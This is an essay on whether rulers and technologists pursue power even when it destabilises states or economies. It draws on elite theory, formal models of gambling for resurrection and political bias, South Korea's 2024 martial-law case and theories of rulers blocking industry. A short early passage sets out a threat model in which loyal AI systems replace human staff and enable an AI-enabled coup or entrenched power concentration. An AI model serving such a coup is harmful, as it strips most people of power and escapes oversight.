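# Do political elites and technologists seek power even when it destabilises the systems they run?

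## What the question asks and what would answer it

Political economists, sociologists and psychologists have long studied why people at the top of a state, an economy or an industry sometimes act in ways that make its breakdown more likely. This behaviour is puzzling because these people tend to have the most to lose from a breakdown. A president loses office if the state collapses, and the head of a company gains little from dominating a market that no longer exists. The same puzzle now arises about the people who build and control artificial intelligence (AI), since some researchers fear that the technology could give very few people unprecedented power.

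Some political elites and technologists have certainly sought power even when it destabilised the systems they ran, so a simple yes is not very informative. In the question, "even when" can mean that a leader knows of the danger and goes ahead, or only that the damage happens while the leader is pursuing power. Evidence for the second, weaker reading is easy to find, and people often present it as evidence for the first.

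### Elites, power and systems

Here, an elite is the small group of people whose positions let them make decisions that bind a whole state, economy or industry. Wealth or talent alone does not qualify someone, so the elite excludes a lottery winner but includes a central bank governor on a civil servant's salary. The heads of large technology companies belong to it to the extent that everyone else has to live with their choices about what to build and who may use it.

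Theorists have long asked why small groups rule. Gaetano Mosca, the Italian theorist who coined the term "ruling class", thought the reason was organisation. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he argues that a hundred men acting together will beat a thousand who are not, because the hundred can deal with the thousand one by one. Vilfredo Pareto contributed the phrase "circulation of elites" for the way one ruling group replaces another. Robert Michels studied the German Social Democratic Party and concluded in 1911 that every large organisation ends up under a few permanent officials. *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (Drochon, 2020) traces this "iron law" to the need for full-time leaders, who can decide faster than a mass meeting, and to a change in the leaders themselves once the party pays their wages. The American sociologist C. Wright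 Mills pointed to centralisation. In a passage of *The Power Elite* (1956) included in the selection *C.Wright Mills On*, he wrote that as the means of decision come into fewer hands, great events often come to depend on small circles of identifiable people.

None of this settles whether the few look after what they rule. Michels thought they do, in a limited way. He argued that organisation leads to power and that power "is always conservative", because officials come to treat the party as an end in itself. By Drochon's account, Michels used this argument to explain why Europe's socialist parties, which depended on the national framework for their existence, did not oppose the First World War. His mentor, Max Weber, had already objected in a letter of December 1910 that the directors of industrial trusts held power and had a revolutionary effect, as had the Jacobins. Both men may be right,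 since the socialist leaders protected their parties but went along with a war that brought down several of the states in which those parties operated. An elite can protect the organisation that pays it while being careless with the larger system around it, so a claim that leaders destabilise "the system" has to specify which system it means.

The usual starting point for defining power is still Weber (1922), *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, which defines it as the probability that one person in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Because power is a probability, it comes in degrees, and a person seeks it as much by fighting to keep what he has as by reaching for more. Weber found this concept too broad for most purposes, so he also defined a narrower one, *Herrschaft* (translated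 as "imperative control"), as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. In his example, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has imperative control only if its managers can issue orders that the other banks carry out as orders.

A technology company's relationship to the rest of society is mostly like that bank's relationship to its cartel. The company can set terms that customers and smaller firms find hard to refuse, but its chief executive can give orders only to its staff. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts Weber's definition in a way that fits such cases. It defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, including when others resist.

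Weber adds that a ruler normally needs an administrative staff to command large numbers of people, and that the staff need reasons to obey. Money alone creates an unstable bond, which is strengthened by custom, personal loyalty, shared ideals and a belief that the ruler is entitled to rule. A ruler can therefore lose power because a fairly small number of subordinates stop obeying, even if the country is doing well. Stead and Hobbs suggest that AI could weaken this dependence by giving a ruler loyal systems in place of officers and officials. If a small group used such systems to seize power illegitimately, that would be an AI-enabled coup.

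A system is a set of units that depend on one another. In finance, the units are banks and the system is the financial sector, as the business professor Ciamac Moallemi explains in Columbia Business School's *Unraveling Systemic Risk* (2011). In a state, the units are ministries, courts, provinces and regiments. Systemic risk is the chance that the whole system breaks down, rather than just one of its units. Kaufman and Scott (2003) defined it this way for banks in *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, and researchers in other fields have since borrowed the definition.

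Kaufman and Scott found three meanings of "systemic risk". In the first, a single large shock hits most of a system's units at once. In the second, one unit's failure causes others to fail in turn, as when bank A defaults on bank B and the loss exceeds B's capital. In the third, a failure makes people suspicious of every unit that resembles the failed one, and they pull out their money before they have found out which units are sound. Political counterparts include a lost war, a secession that leads neighbouring provinces to secede, and a purge after which every general wonders whether he is next.

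A system can survive the failure of a very large member. Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest bank in the United States when it failed in 1984, and nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer covered every creditor. The staff of the House Banking Committee calculated that without this cover, twenty-seven other banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss. By the same standard, a coup that removes a president but leaves the courts and tax offices working falls short of a breakdown of the state.

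Kaufman and Scott found little if any evidence from cases like this that the failure of one American bank had brought down solvent ones. That finding is harder to accept after the financial crisis that began four years later. Moallemi concluded from that crisis that nobody can measure or manage systemic risk one firm at a time, yet regulators were still writing rules for individual firms. A leader who watches only the health of his own organisation can honestly miss a danger to the whole system.

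A system can also break down without chaos. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only when AI lets a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower most people, and when the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. The resulting dictatorship might be very stable even though the constitution before it had broken down, so whether the change counts as destabilising again depends on which system one means.

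### Five claims that people run together

If a ruler purges his officer corps and leaves the army barely able to fight, at least five things could be true of him.

The ruler may know that the purge endangers the state and accept the danger to stay in control. People usually mean this when they say that elites put power first. The claim is stronger than it looks, because it implies that he wants control itself and not only what it brings. He would turn down an offer of the same income, safety and policies under another ruler. Evidence for the claim would be a refusal of this kind, along with private evidence that he understood the danger.

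He may instead accept the danger for another benefit, such as staying out of prison, making a fortune or achieving a reform he believes in. In that case he should take the offer. If a dictator leaves once he has a believable guarantee of immunity, he wanted the immunity. Similarly, a founder who sells for a high enough price wanted the money. Refusals are harder to interpret because a successor can break a promise of immunity. A ruler who cares nothing for power itself may still cling to it because nobody can make him a promise he can trust.

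A leader may purge because he believes that a rival would otherwise move first. The best evidence of this is what he does when the rivalry changes. If the rival drops out, he should stop purging, and if both sides could accept a limit that each can check, he should want that limit. If he keeps taking the same risks with no rival in sight, he had another reason. The same test applies to a company head who says that a competitor would build the dangerous product anyway. Anyone can make that excuse, and it is flattering, so the speaker's own word for it should count for little.

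A leader may not see the danger to the system. If so, his private papers, and not just his speeches, should contain low estimates of the risk. He should also leave his own money and family exposed to a collapse, and good evidence should change his mind. Cases are harder to judge when the evidence was within reach and he never asked for it, because he may have been avoiding an inconvenient answer.

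He may instead want the instability itself. To show this, one would need a case where he wrecked the institutions to gain a position he could have reached while leaving them standing, by a route that was no harder or riskier. That choice would show that the wreckage was part of what he wanted.

An outsider sees the same purge in all five cases. A later collapse is weak evidence too. It suggests that the risk was real but doesn't show whether the ruler knew of it, and equally dangerous bids for power may have ended without incident and so be missing from lists of disasters. A ruler can also fear his rival, enjoy command and underestimate the danger at the same time. The useful evidence comes from choices that required a sacrifice, private records, changes in circumstance that remove one motive and leave the others, and experiments that measure how much people will give up for control itself.

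### When a bid for control pays

Some arithmetic helps to keep the motives apart. Call any act meant to win, extend or keep power a bid for control. Let Vc be the value to the actor of winning control, V0 the value of carrying on as now, and Vb the value to the actor if the system breaks down. Let r be the chance that the bid breaks the system. If the bid succeeds whenever the system survives, then on average it is worth

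(1 − r) × Vc + r × Vb

and it pays when this comes to more than V0. Rearranging, the bid pays when r is below

r* = (Vc − V0) / (Vc − Vb).

The break-even risk r* is the highest chance of breakdown at which a bid for power is still worthwhile for the actor. The numerator is what the actor gains by winning, compared with the present, and the denominator is the difference in value between winning and collapse. Only differences in value affect r*, so the scale is arbitrary. The figures below set control at 100 for each ruler and an unprotected collapse at 0.

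| Actor | Vc | V0 | Vb | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure ruler | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20% |
| Ruler about to fall | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Ruler protected from collapse | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40% |
| Citizen who would be worse off under the new ruler | 30 | 50 | 0 | none |

The secure ruler already has most of what a successful bid could give him, yet he will still accept as much as a one-in-five chance of wrecking the state. The ruler about to fall has the same ambitions and would suffer just as much in a collapse, but he will accept a nine-in-ten chance. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, which means taking a bad bet because only a win can keep one in office. A secure ruler with money abroad and a safe place of exile will accept twice as much risk as one without them. For the citizen, Vc is the value of living under whoever wins. This is lower than the value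 of the present, so the top of the fraction is negative and she would oppose the bid even if it were certain to leave the system intact. All four could agree on how dangerous a bid is and still disagree about whether anyone should make it.

Each of the usual explanations of elite recklessness changes one of these quantities. Fear of removal lowers V0. Protection from loss raises Vb. Mills made this point in moral terms in an essay that the magazine Variant quotes, where he wrote of powerful men "who do not themselves suffer the violent results of their own decisions". A taste for control raises Vc. If Vc is 160 instead of 100, the secure ruler's limit rises from 20% to 50%. Misjudgement lowers the r that the actor perceives but doesn't change the limit. A secure ruler who thinks a bid carries a 10% risk when it carries 40% goes ahead, though he would have held back had he known the true risk.

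A dangerous rival also lowers V0, because carrying on as now is no longer safe. If the secure ruler sees an even chance that the rival will take everything from him, V0 falls from 80 to 40 and his break-even risk rises to 60%. If someone prefers the prospect of breakdown to the present, Vb is higher than V0 and the break-even risk is above 100%, so no level of risk to the system will deter him. The formula cannot separate a love of control from a love of what control brings, since both raise Vc. Only observations like the refused offer can separate the two.

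Ellsberg (1960) used a threshold of this sort to study nuclear war in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. He defined the "critical risk" as the probability the Soviet Union would have to assign to an American nuclear attack for striking first to look as good as waiting. His formula differs because in his problem the danger comes from waiting, so more danger makes a strike more attractive. Suppose that peace is worth 100 to the Soviet leaders, striking first 60 and being struck first 0. They will strike once they put the chance of an attack above 40%. If new American weapons make being struck first much worse, say −100, the threshold falls to 20%.

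The numbers are only an illustration, but Ellsberg drew the same conclusion about a real proposal to place vulnerable intermediate-range missiles in Europe. He argued that the missiles would do little to disrupt a well-planned Soviet strike but would make an American strike far worse for the Soviets, so a weaker Soviet suspicion of an American strike would be enough to set off a war. This could happen even if neither side wanted war and each was wrong only about the other's intentions. The claim about rivals is therefore more credible than it sounds when a politician offers it as an excuse.

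The break-even rule makes several simplifications, the main one being that a bid succeeds unless the system breaks down. Real bids can also fail while the system survives, and the plotters go to prison. If a bid has a further 10% chance of failing this way and leaving the actor with nothing, the highest risk of collapse that the secure ruler would accept falls from 20% to 10%, while the limit for the ruler about to fall drops from 90% to 80%. With a 20% chance of prison, the secure ruler would not bid at all. The simple rule therefore overstates the risk that people will accept, and the overstatement is proportionally largest for those who are secure. The rule also treats each bid separately. A ruler who makes ten bids, each with a 5% chance of collapse, runs a total risk of about 40%.

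A worse problem is that an observer can make any reckless act look rational by assigning a high enough Vc afterwards. The values and the estimate of r are also the actor's own, and an outsider may get both wrong. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture on threats that he first gave in 1959, stressed that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, and he claimed only that his own 1960 framework was "a machine for asking useful questions". The rule can explain an act only if at least some of the values come from evidence other than the act itself, such as what happened to earlier rulers who lost office, how much wealth the actor had moved out of reach of a collapse, which settlements he turned down, and what he told people who had no reason to repeat it.

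## Why rulers who fear removal take larger risks

A ruler who is about to fall accepts a far higher risk of breakdown than a secure one under the break-even formula, but that result rested on invented numbers. Political scientists have studied whether real leaders behave this way, mostly by looking at wars, because wars are well documented and losing one can bring down a state.

### How a losing leader comes to prefer a bad bet

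*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994), the starting point for most later work, treats the leader as an agent of the public. The public cannot properly supervise him, above all in foreign affairs, where he knows far more than it does. Voters want him to fight only worthwhile wars, but they cannot read his intelligence reports or tell how eager he is to fight, so they judge him by how the war turns out and vote him out if he loses.

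The threat of removal discourages an aggressive leader from starting a war, but it does harm once a war is going badly. The leader then expects to lose office if he makes peace, and a worse defeat would add nothing to that penalty. Only a victory can keep him in office, so he fights on at odds that the voters would refuse.

Suppose a country would lose one province if it made peace today. If it fights on, it has a 20% chance of winning and losing nothing, and an 80% chance of losing three provinces. Fighting on would lose it 2.4 provinces on average, so the public would rather stop. But if the leader will be re-elected only if the country wins, he has a 20% chance of staying in office by fighting on and no chance if he makes peace. If he had at least a 25% chance of staying in office after making peace, he would prefer peace too.

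Voters could try to discourage a leader from prolonging a losing war by promising to keep him in office if he admits failure early. But they may break the promise once he has stopped fighting and a rival with a cleaner record is standing against him. This is a commitment problem, in which the parties to a bargain cannot guarantee that they will honour it later. If voters did keep such promises, an adventurous leader could start wars knowing that he could back out and stay in office.

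In Downs and Rocke's account the trouble starts with what the leader knows and the public doesn't. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that the gamble can make sense even when everybody knows everything. They scored the outcome of a war from 0 (worst for the leader's country) to 1 (best) and assumed that the leader cares only about keeping office. He keeps it if at least half of the selectorate, the people with a say in choosing the leader, supports him. In the simplest case each member supports him with a probability equal to the outcome x, and the chance that he survives is roughly

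Φ(√n × (x − ½))

where n is the size of the selectorate and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability.

In a selectorate of 100 people, a leader whose war is heading for an outcome of 0.4 has about a 16% chance of keeping power if he settles for that. A gamble with an even chance of moving the outcome to 0.6 or 0.2 leaves the average at 0.4 but raises his chance to 42%. A leader heading for 0.6 has an 84% chance if he settles and only 58% if he takes a gamble of the same size. Neither leader likes risk for its own sake, but the losing leader would even take a bet that lowers the expected outcome. A 35% chance of 0.6 and a 65% chance of 0.1 average out to about 0.28, yet still give him a 29% chance of keeping power.

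Goemans and Fey tested this reasoning on Germany in the winter of 1916–17. By their account, the political leadership was so desperate for a peace that would let it stay in power that it launched unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing this would probably bring the United States into the war. The British understood how dangerous the submarines were but would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. This fits the model, in which an opponent may prefer facing the gamble to granting the terms a desperate leader would accept. The United States declared war in April 1917, and the German monarchy fell in November 1918.

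The German case is good evidence that leaders knowingly took one large risk, but weaker evidence that they expected to lose. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, argued in a December 1916 memorandum that submarines could force Britain to make peace within about five months, before American help could matter much. If leaders believed him, they thought the submarine campaign was a good bet, and misjudgement explains part of their decision.

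Leaders can also keep fighting for reasons unrelated to punishment. In *Rebel tactics*, Bueno de Mesquita (2017) modelled rebel leaders who continue irregular warfare for longer than their short-term interests justify, especially when military fortunes vary widely. A rebel who keeps a small force in the field can benefit if conditions improve. So a long losing war is not by itself evidence that a leader feared losing power.

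### What happens to leaders after they lose

The leader in the simple model can lose only his job. Real leaders may also lose their liberty or their lives, and *War and Punishment* (Goemans 2000) argues that this risk changes what they fight for. In his theory, a war should end once both sides have learned enough about each other's strength to agree on its likely outcome. The side that expects to lose should then lower its demands, but whether its leader does so depends on how much worse a disastrous defeat would be for him than a modest one.

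In a democracy, a leader who accepts a modest defeat will probably lose office but can go home safely. A dictator with an effective police force may stay in office after a modest defeat, but a disaster could destroy the force that protects him. Both therefore have a reason to cut their losses. Goemans expected rulers to take larger risks in mixed regimes, where several groups compete for power and much of the population is excluded from it. The ruler of such a regime has many enemies he cannot fully repress. Even a modest defeat may bring him exile, prison or death, so a catastrophic defeat adds little to his punishment. He keeps his war aims high, or raises them in the hope of winning enough to buy off his critics.

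To test the theory, Goemans statistically compared the length of many wars and the fate of the leaders involved, then followed Germany, Russia, France and Britain through the First World War. A statistical link between regime type and long wars could have many causes, but the case studies can show whether leaders talked about their own survival. Because they cover only four countries in one war, they cannot show how common such reasoning is.

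There is strong evidence that some ways of losing office are far more dangerous than others. Of the leaders who left by regular means, such as an election defeat, only about 8% ended up in exile, in prison or dead. Among those who fell irregularly, for instance in a coup, the figure was 80%. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of country in which coups happen, since a regime that settles disputes by force may treat every fallen ruler badly. Whatever the cause, a ruler can judge his own danger by how he is likely to lose office.

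Chiozza and Goemans (2011) base their theory of how wars begin on how leaders expect to lose office. In their theory, a leader who expects a coup or a revolution has much to gain from an international conflict and little to lose, while the reverse is true of one who expects to leave by an ordinary route, such as an election. They tested this on more than eighty years of international conflict and in a separate historical study of Central American leaders between 1848 and 1918. They used hazard models, which estimate how far a given factor raises or lowers the rate at which leaders lose office at any moment. They estimated ordinary exits and forcible removals separately, because a factor can speed up one without affecting the other, and added a term for countries whose leaders fall unusually often for unmeasured reasons.

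Leaders at high risk of forcible removal were more inclined to start conflicts, which supported the theory. This link may have another explanation, though, because an insurgency with bases across the border would both threaten a ruler and give him a real military reason to attack his neighbour. The Central American study helps address this objection because it follows individual leaders and what they faced, though coups and cross-border plots were routine in that region.

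### Mixed findings on diversionary war

The evidence is mixed for the cruder, popular version of this idea, that any leader in political trouble will be tempted by diversionary war, which means starting a conflict abroad to win support at home. Some of it points the other way. *Peace Through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) found that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose.

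Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers have tested the idea. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, pointed out that the theory is about leaders, but the great majority of studies used data on countries, which can miss the difference between a president in his first month and one who is about to fall. They also objected that almost no study had allowed for causation in both directions. A leader's weakness may lead to a conflict, but the conflict also changes his chances of staying in office, and he knows this when he decides whether to fight. Foreign governments may also see that a neighbouring leader needs a fight and avoid giving him an excuse, in which case the attempts researchers are looking for never happen.

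Distinguishing between kinds of exit could reconcile the findings. A leader who is likely to lose an election can retire and perhaps run again, and a failed war would ruin those prospects. If most insecure leaders in a sample are in that position, insecurity will be associated with peace on average, even if the few who expect a coup act recklessly. I find this explanation persuasive, but with some caution, because the same two researchers proposed it after finding the awkward result. The explanation rules out the simple claim that unpopular leaders are dangerous.

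### When a leader gains more than his share

A leader's interests can differ from his country's even when nobody threatens his position. *Political Bias and War* (2007), by the economists Jackson and Morelli, measures this difference as "political bias", which is the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war as the country as a whole would. A leader might have a bias above 1 because he would keep the spoils, or because victory would bring him glory or power.

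Without any bargaining, the leader of country j wants to attack country i when

B × p × G × wᵢ > [C + (1 − p) × G] × wⱼ

Here B is his bias, p is his country's chance of winning, and wᵢ and wⱼ are the two countries' wealth. C is the fraction of its wealth each side loses by fighting, and G is the fraction of the loser's wealth the winner takes.

In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each side 10% of its wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's. Each country expects to gain 20 (half of 40) and lose 30 (the cost of 10, plus half of 40), so war leaves it 10 worse off on average. Suppose one leader owns 1% of his country's wealth but would keep 3% of anything it won. His bias is the ratio of those shares, which is 3. He expects to gain 0.6 and lose 0.3, so he wants the war, as would a leader with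 any bias above 1.5.

The other country can offer to pay the biased leader not to fight. If its own leader is unbiased, he will pay up to 10, the average cost of the war to his country. The biased leader keeps 3% of that payment, or 0.3, which equals what he expected to gain from fighting, so the two sides can keep the peace. A leader with a bias of 5 would demand at least 14. The other leader won't pay that much, so the countries fight a war from which both expect a net loss.

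Two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war if the one who takes the money cannot attack afterwards. Without such a guarantee, paying too much can lead to war. Jackson and Morelli give an example in which a payment of 8 prevents a war but a payment of 10 causes one, because the extra money raises the aggressor's chance of winning to three in four.

Their model also helps explain the mixed findings on insecure leaders. A politician who would lose office after a defeat may weigh the losses from war more heavily than his country does, which gives him a bias below 1. In that case, fear of removal makes him cautious, at least until he is already losing.

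Citizens may want a leader who is biased towards war, because other countries will pay more to placate a hawk. The danger is that both countries choose hawks and no payment can satisfy them both. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* later extended the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time. In that version, a country that can select its leader always selects one who is biased towards war, and war sometimes breaks out only after a substantial delay.

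### South Korea's martial law as a test

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. This is a useful test of the simple theory because the courts have since examined the episode in detail and Yoon was not in the position the theory describes.

South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol was politically weak. Opposition parties had won 192 of the National Assembly's 300 seats in April 2024, and his approval rating was around 20%. But impeachment required 200 votes, so the opposition needed help from his own party to remove him. His single five-year term ran until May 2027, and he was heading for an ordinary exit, which should have made him careful according to Chiozza and Goemans's theory.

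Even an ordinary exit from the South Korean presidency can be dangerous. Presidents are immune from most prosecutions only while in office, and several of Yoon Suk Yeol's predecessors had gone to prison. Yoon faced some legal risk himself. In November 2026 an appeal court upheld a suspended eighteen-month sentence against him for false statements in his election campaign, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean ex-President Yoon faces possible election invalidation after suspended sentence upheld* (2026). His wife, Kim Keon Hee, is serving four years over share manipulation and expensive gifts, and an appeal court has acquitted Yoon in a case about free opinion polls, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, which draws on a Korea Herald overview. If he declared martial law to escape such cases, he made his position much worse, because it has brought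 him a life sentence.

The trial court that imposed that sentence in February 2026 concluded that Yoon had conspired with his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to paralyse parliament with armed troops and subvert the constitutional order, according to Gamereactor's *South Korean court sentences ex-president Yoon to life for insurrection*. Yoon denies this. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports that he told the appeal court in his final statement that he had meant to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power. The trial court's finding is strong evidence that he wanted to stop parliament from working. It is weaker evidence of his motive, which could have been fear of prosecution, anger at obstruction or a sincere belief that his opponents endangered the country.

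A separate case against Yoon comes closer to diversionary conflict. Prosecutors accused him of ordering drone flights over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, and said a drone crash had leaked military secrets. A trial court sentenced him to thirty years, which the Seoul High Court cut to twenty-three on 4 December 2026 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). His lawyers say the flights were a response to the thousands of rubbish-filled balloons North Korea had sent south. If the conviction stands, it will be much better evidence of knowing risk-taking than the martial law declaration alone, because it will mean that a president risked a clash with a nuclear-armed neighbour for the sake of a struggle at home.

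Yoon's subordinates did little to stop him beforehand. Several of the eleven cabinet members he called to his office, including the prime minister, said he told them of his decision and did not ask for their views. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports the courts' findings that he had failed to give nine others a proper chance to take part, and that he had falsified the official proclamation to hide this and later destroyed it. The cover-up suggests that he knew he had broken the rules, though not that he expected the crisis that followed.

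Lawmakers broke through a blockade of soldiers and police and voted to repeal martial law, and the cabinet lifted it after about six hours. The National Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December with 204 votes, so some members of his own party must have voted for it. His declaration of martial law had given his opponents the majority they had lacked for removing him. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. The state did not break down, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the affair paralysed politics and high-level diplomacy and rattled financial markets, and that the turmoil eased only after a new president was elected that June.

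Yoon's resistance to arrest fits gambling for resurrection better than his declaration of martial law does. By January 2025 he had lost his powers and faced arrest for insurrection, so further resistance could add little to his punishment. He used the Presidential Security Service, the armed agency that guarded him, to obstruct investigators from another arm of the state who had a court warrant. The agents held human-chain drills and put up barbed wire, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence*.

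In a final ruling on 9 July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for this obstruction and related offences. It rejected his argument that the anti-corruption agency had no authority to investigate him for insurrection, which will probably matter in his other trials, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. The appeal court will rule on his life sentence on 26 January 2027, and the special counsel has again asked for the death penalty.

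Fear alone makes it hard to explain how two of Yoon's predecessors behaved. Park Geun-hye left the presidential residence two days after the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017, and she was in jail within three weeks. She was in a worse position than Yoon in early December 2024, since her impeachment had already succeeded, yet she did not use force to stay. Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had taken power in a coup, handed over the presidency in 1988 although he had serious crimes to answer for. He may have felt safe because his successor, Roh Tae-woo, was an old ally. In 1996 a court sentenced Chun to death, and he spent about two years in custody before a pardon freed him. A ruler who would be in danger after leaving office has a motive to gamble, but he must also foresee that danger and have a gamble he thinks might work.

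## Why rulers weaken the states and economies they depend on

Few rulers start a war, but all of them make routine decisions about taxes, courts, railways and armies. In these decisions, even a selfish ruler has a good reason to look after his country, because his income comes from it. The economist Mancur Olson developed this idea into a general theory of dictatorship, which is the best case against the claim that rulers put their own power ahead of the system they run.

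### The ruler as owner of the country

The Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily and pocketed much of the money. Most of them apparently still preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit who plundered a place and moved on. Olson (1993) explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because someone else will take whatever he leaves. A ruler who stays has to think about next year's harvest, so he takes only part of what people produce and drives other thieves away. He will also build a road if it brings him more in tax than it costs.

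Olson said that such a ruler has an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in the whole system large enough that he gains by keeping it healthy. How well he looks after the country depends on the size of that stake. If he collects a third of any rise in national income, he will spend another dollar on roads only if it adds at least three dollars to that income. He also stops taking more for himself when collecting another dollar would reduce national income by three dollars, because he bears a third of the loss.

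| Who decides | Share of national income they receive | Cost to the country at which they stop taking another dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Typical American lobby | 1% | $100 |
| Ruler who takes a third in tax | 33% | $3 |
| Ruler who takes half in tax | 50% | $2 |
| Majority that earns 60% and transfers a further 20% to itself | 80% | $1.25 |

By this reasoning, a greedy dictator protects the economy far better than a lobby does, because a lobby bears almost none of the damage it causes. A democratic majority does the least harm because its members also earn their living in the economy they tax.

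All this assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose he collects 30 a year in tax and could seize his subjects' ships and warehouses for a one-time gain of 150. Nobody would invest after that, so his tax revenue would fall to 5 a year. Ignoring interest, he gains from the seizure if he expects to last less than six years. A ruler with a one-in-ten chance of losing power each year can expect to last ten years, so he keeps taxing. If the chance rises to one in three, he can expect to last only three years, so he seizes the property.

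These figures are invented, but Olson reached the same conclusion. A ruler with no reason to care about his country's future output behaves like a roving bandit. He repudiates his debts, prints money and confiscates any asset worth more than the tax he will have time to collect on it. Olson thought this was why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and why so many societies accepted hereditary succession although the king's son was rarely the best person for the job. A king who wants his son to inherit a rich country has a reason to care about its output after his own death.

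Olson's theory therefore attributes bad government to small stakes and short horizons. It is less able to explain why a ruler with a large stake and a long horizon would still hold his country back. Nicholas I of Russia reigned for thirty years, had an heir and belonged to a dynasty that had ruled since 1613. His government feared industry, even though it would have given him more to tax.

### When growth makes a ruler easier to remove

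In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) attribute this behaviour to the "political replacement effect", in which rulers tend to block useful change when it makes them more likely to lose power. A ruler would welcome a richer country if he could be sure of still governing it, but the change that makes it richer may also strengthen his opponents.

In their model, A stands for a country's technology, including its laws and economic institutions. In each period the ruler decides whether to adopt an improvement that costs nothing and raises A to αA, where α is greater than 1. The citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace him and decide whether to do so. A new ruler always adopts the improvement, because he has no old position to protect. The ruler taxes the country's output and gets nothing after losing power.

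The cost of replacing a ruler is partly a matter of luck, but it also depends on what he decided. On average it is μ × A if he adopted the improvement and γ × μ × A if he blocked it. So μ measures how hard he is to remove once things have changed, and γ measures how many times larger his advantage is under the old arrangements. The citizens also have an extra reason to remove a ruler who blocks, since his successor will bring in the improvement. The ruler's chance of staying in power works out at ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks, and neither can go below 0 or above 1. Power is worth α times as much with the better technology, so he blocks when

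½ + γμ − (α − 1) > α × (½ + μ)

Suppose the improvement makes the country 10% richer (α = 1.1) and the ruler's advantage is three times as large under the old arrangements (γ = 3). In the table, the value of holding power with certainty in the unimproved country is 1.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of staying if he adopts | Value of adopting | Chance of staying if he blocks | Value of blocking | Choice |
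|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 40% | 0.40 | adopts |
| 0.10 | 60% | 0.66 | 70% | 0.70 | blocks |
| 0.15 | 65% | 0.72 | 85% | 0.85 | blocks |
| 0.30 | 80% | 0.88 | 100% | 1.00 | blocks |
| 0.50 | 100% | 1.10 | 100% | 1.00 | adopts |

A ruler with no advantage over his rivals adopts the improvement because the citizens will probably throw him out if he doesn't. A fully entrenched ruler adopts it because nobody can remove him either way and it brings him extra revenue. Rulers in between block it. One with an advantage of 0.15 gives up a tenth more revenue to raise his chance of staying in power from 65% to 85%. More political competition can therefore make government better or worse, depending on how much there was to begin with.

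A large enough gain overcomes the ruler's resistance. If the improvement made the country 50% richer, blocking it would leave the same ruler with only a 45% chance of surviving, so he would adopt it. However, an invention that changes the economy that much may also weaken him more, which the model represents as a higher γ.

The result depends on the assumption that change weakens the ruler. If γ is 1, he never blocks anything. Acemoglu and Robinson gave several reasons for expecting γ to be higher. New industries may enrich people outside the ruling group, who can use their money to contest power. A ruler has also learned where trouble tends to start. If he has 1,200 soldiers and knows which three of his twelve provinces are restless, he can put 400 in each. Once economic change makes it impossible to tell where the next revolt will begin, he can put only 100 in each of the twelve.

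They also found that a ruler is more likely to block change if he receives a large income that does not depend on the new technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. He would lose more if he lost office, and he has less to gain from industry. A well-educated workforce makes him less likely to block change because it makes industry more productive.

A dangerous neighbour makes blocking less attractive, since a backward country is easier to conquer. Suppose an enemy has a 50% chance of conquering the country if it stagnates and a 45% chance if it modernises. A ruler with an advantage of 0.10 now adopts the improvement he would otherwise have blocked, but the ruler with an advantage of 0.15 still blocks it. His chance of surviving both the enemy and his own subjects is about 43% if he blocks and 36% if he adopts. He knowingly accepts a higher risk of foreign conquest because blocking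 reduces his risk of losing power to someone at home by even more.

### Who blocked the railways

Acemoglu and Robinson used the model to interpret the spread of industry in the nineteenth century. The best evidence for it comes from the Habsburg and Russian courts, because officials there gave political reasons for resisting industry. The Habsburg emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", in the words of the historian Jerome Blum, whom they quote. The first such line came only after his death in 1835. High officials also opposed large factories, fearing that industrial workers would carry revolutionary ideas. In Russia, Nicholas I's finance minister, Count Kankrin, rejected proposals for railways, arguing that they encouraged useless travel and a restless spirit.

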